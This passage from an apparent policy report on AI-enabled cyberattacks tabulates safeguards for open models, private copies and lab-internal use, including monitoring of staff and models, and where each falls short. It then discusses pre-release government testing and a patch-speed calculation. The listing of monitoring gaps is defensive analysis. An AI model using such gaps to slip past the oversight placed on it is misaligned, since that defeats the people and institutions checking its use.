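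| Open models on rented servers | monitoring by the hosting company | hosts that don't look |
| Private copies of open models | testing before release, better defenses at the target | anything that depends on watching the user |
| Inside the labs | isolated tests, monitoring of staff and models, checks before internal use, protection of the weights | employees and clusters that monitoring doesn't cover |

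Governments can test an open model before its developer publishes the weights. On July 23, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a week before the weights were due. But a week is short, and neither government can make a Chinese developer wait.

The remaining protection against attackers who run private copies is to fix flaws in the months before open models catch up. Suppose defenders use a frontier model to find a set of flaws, and software owners fix 1% of those still open each day. After four months, 30% are still open, and after seven months, 12%. If owners fixed 3% a day instead, only about 3% would be open after four months. Under these assumptions, tripling the speed of repairs helps more than lengthening open models' lag from four months to seven, and it protects against attackers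 whatever model they use.

The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result takes the same approach. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Johnson reports that the rush to fix flaws found by AI seems to have contributed to some of November's technology outages, but an organization that exposes fewer systems to the internet has fewer urgent fixes to install.
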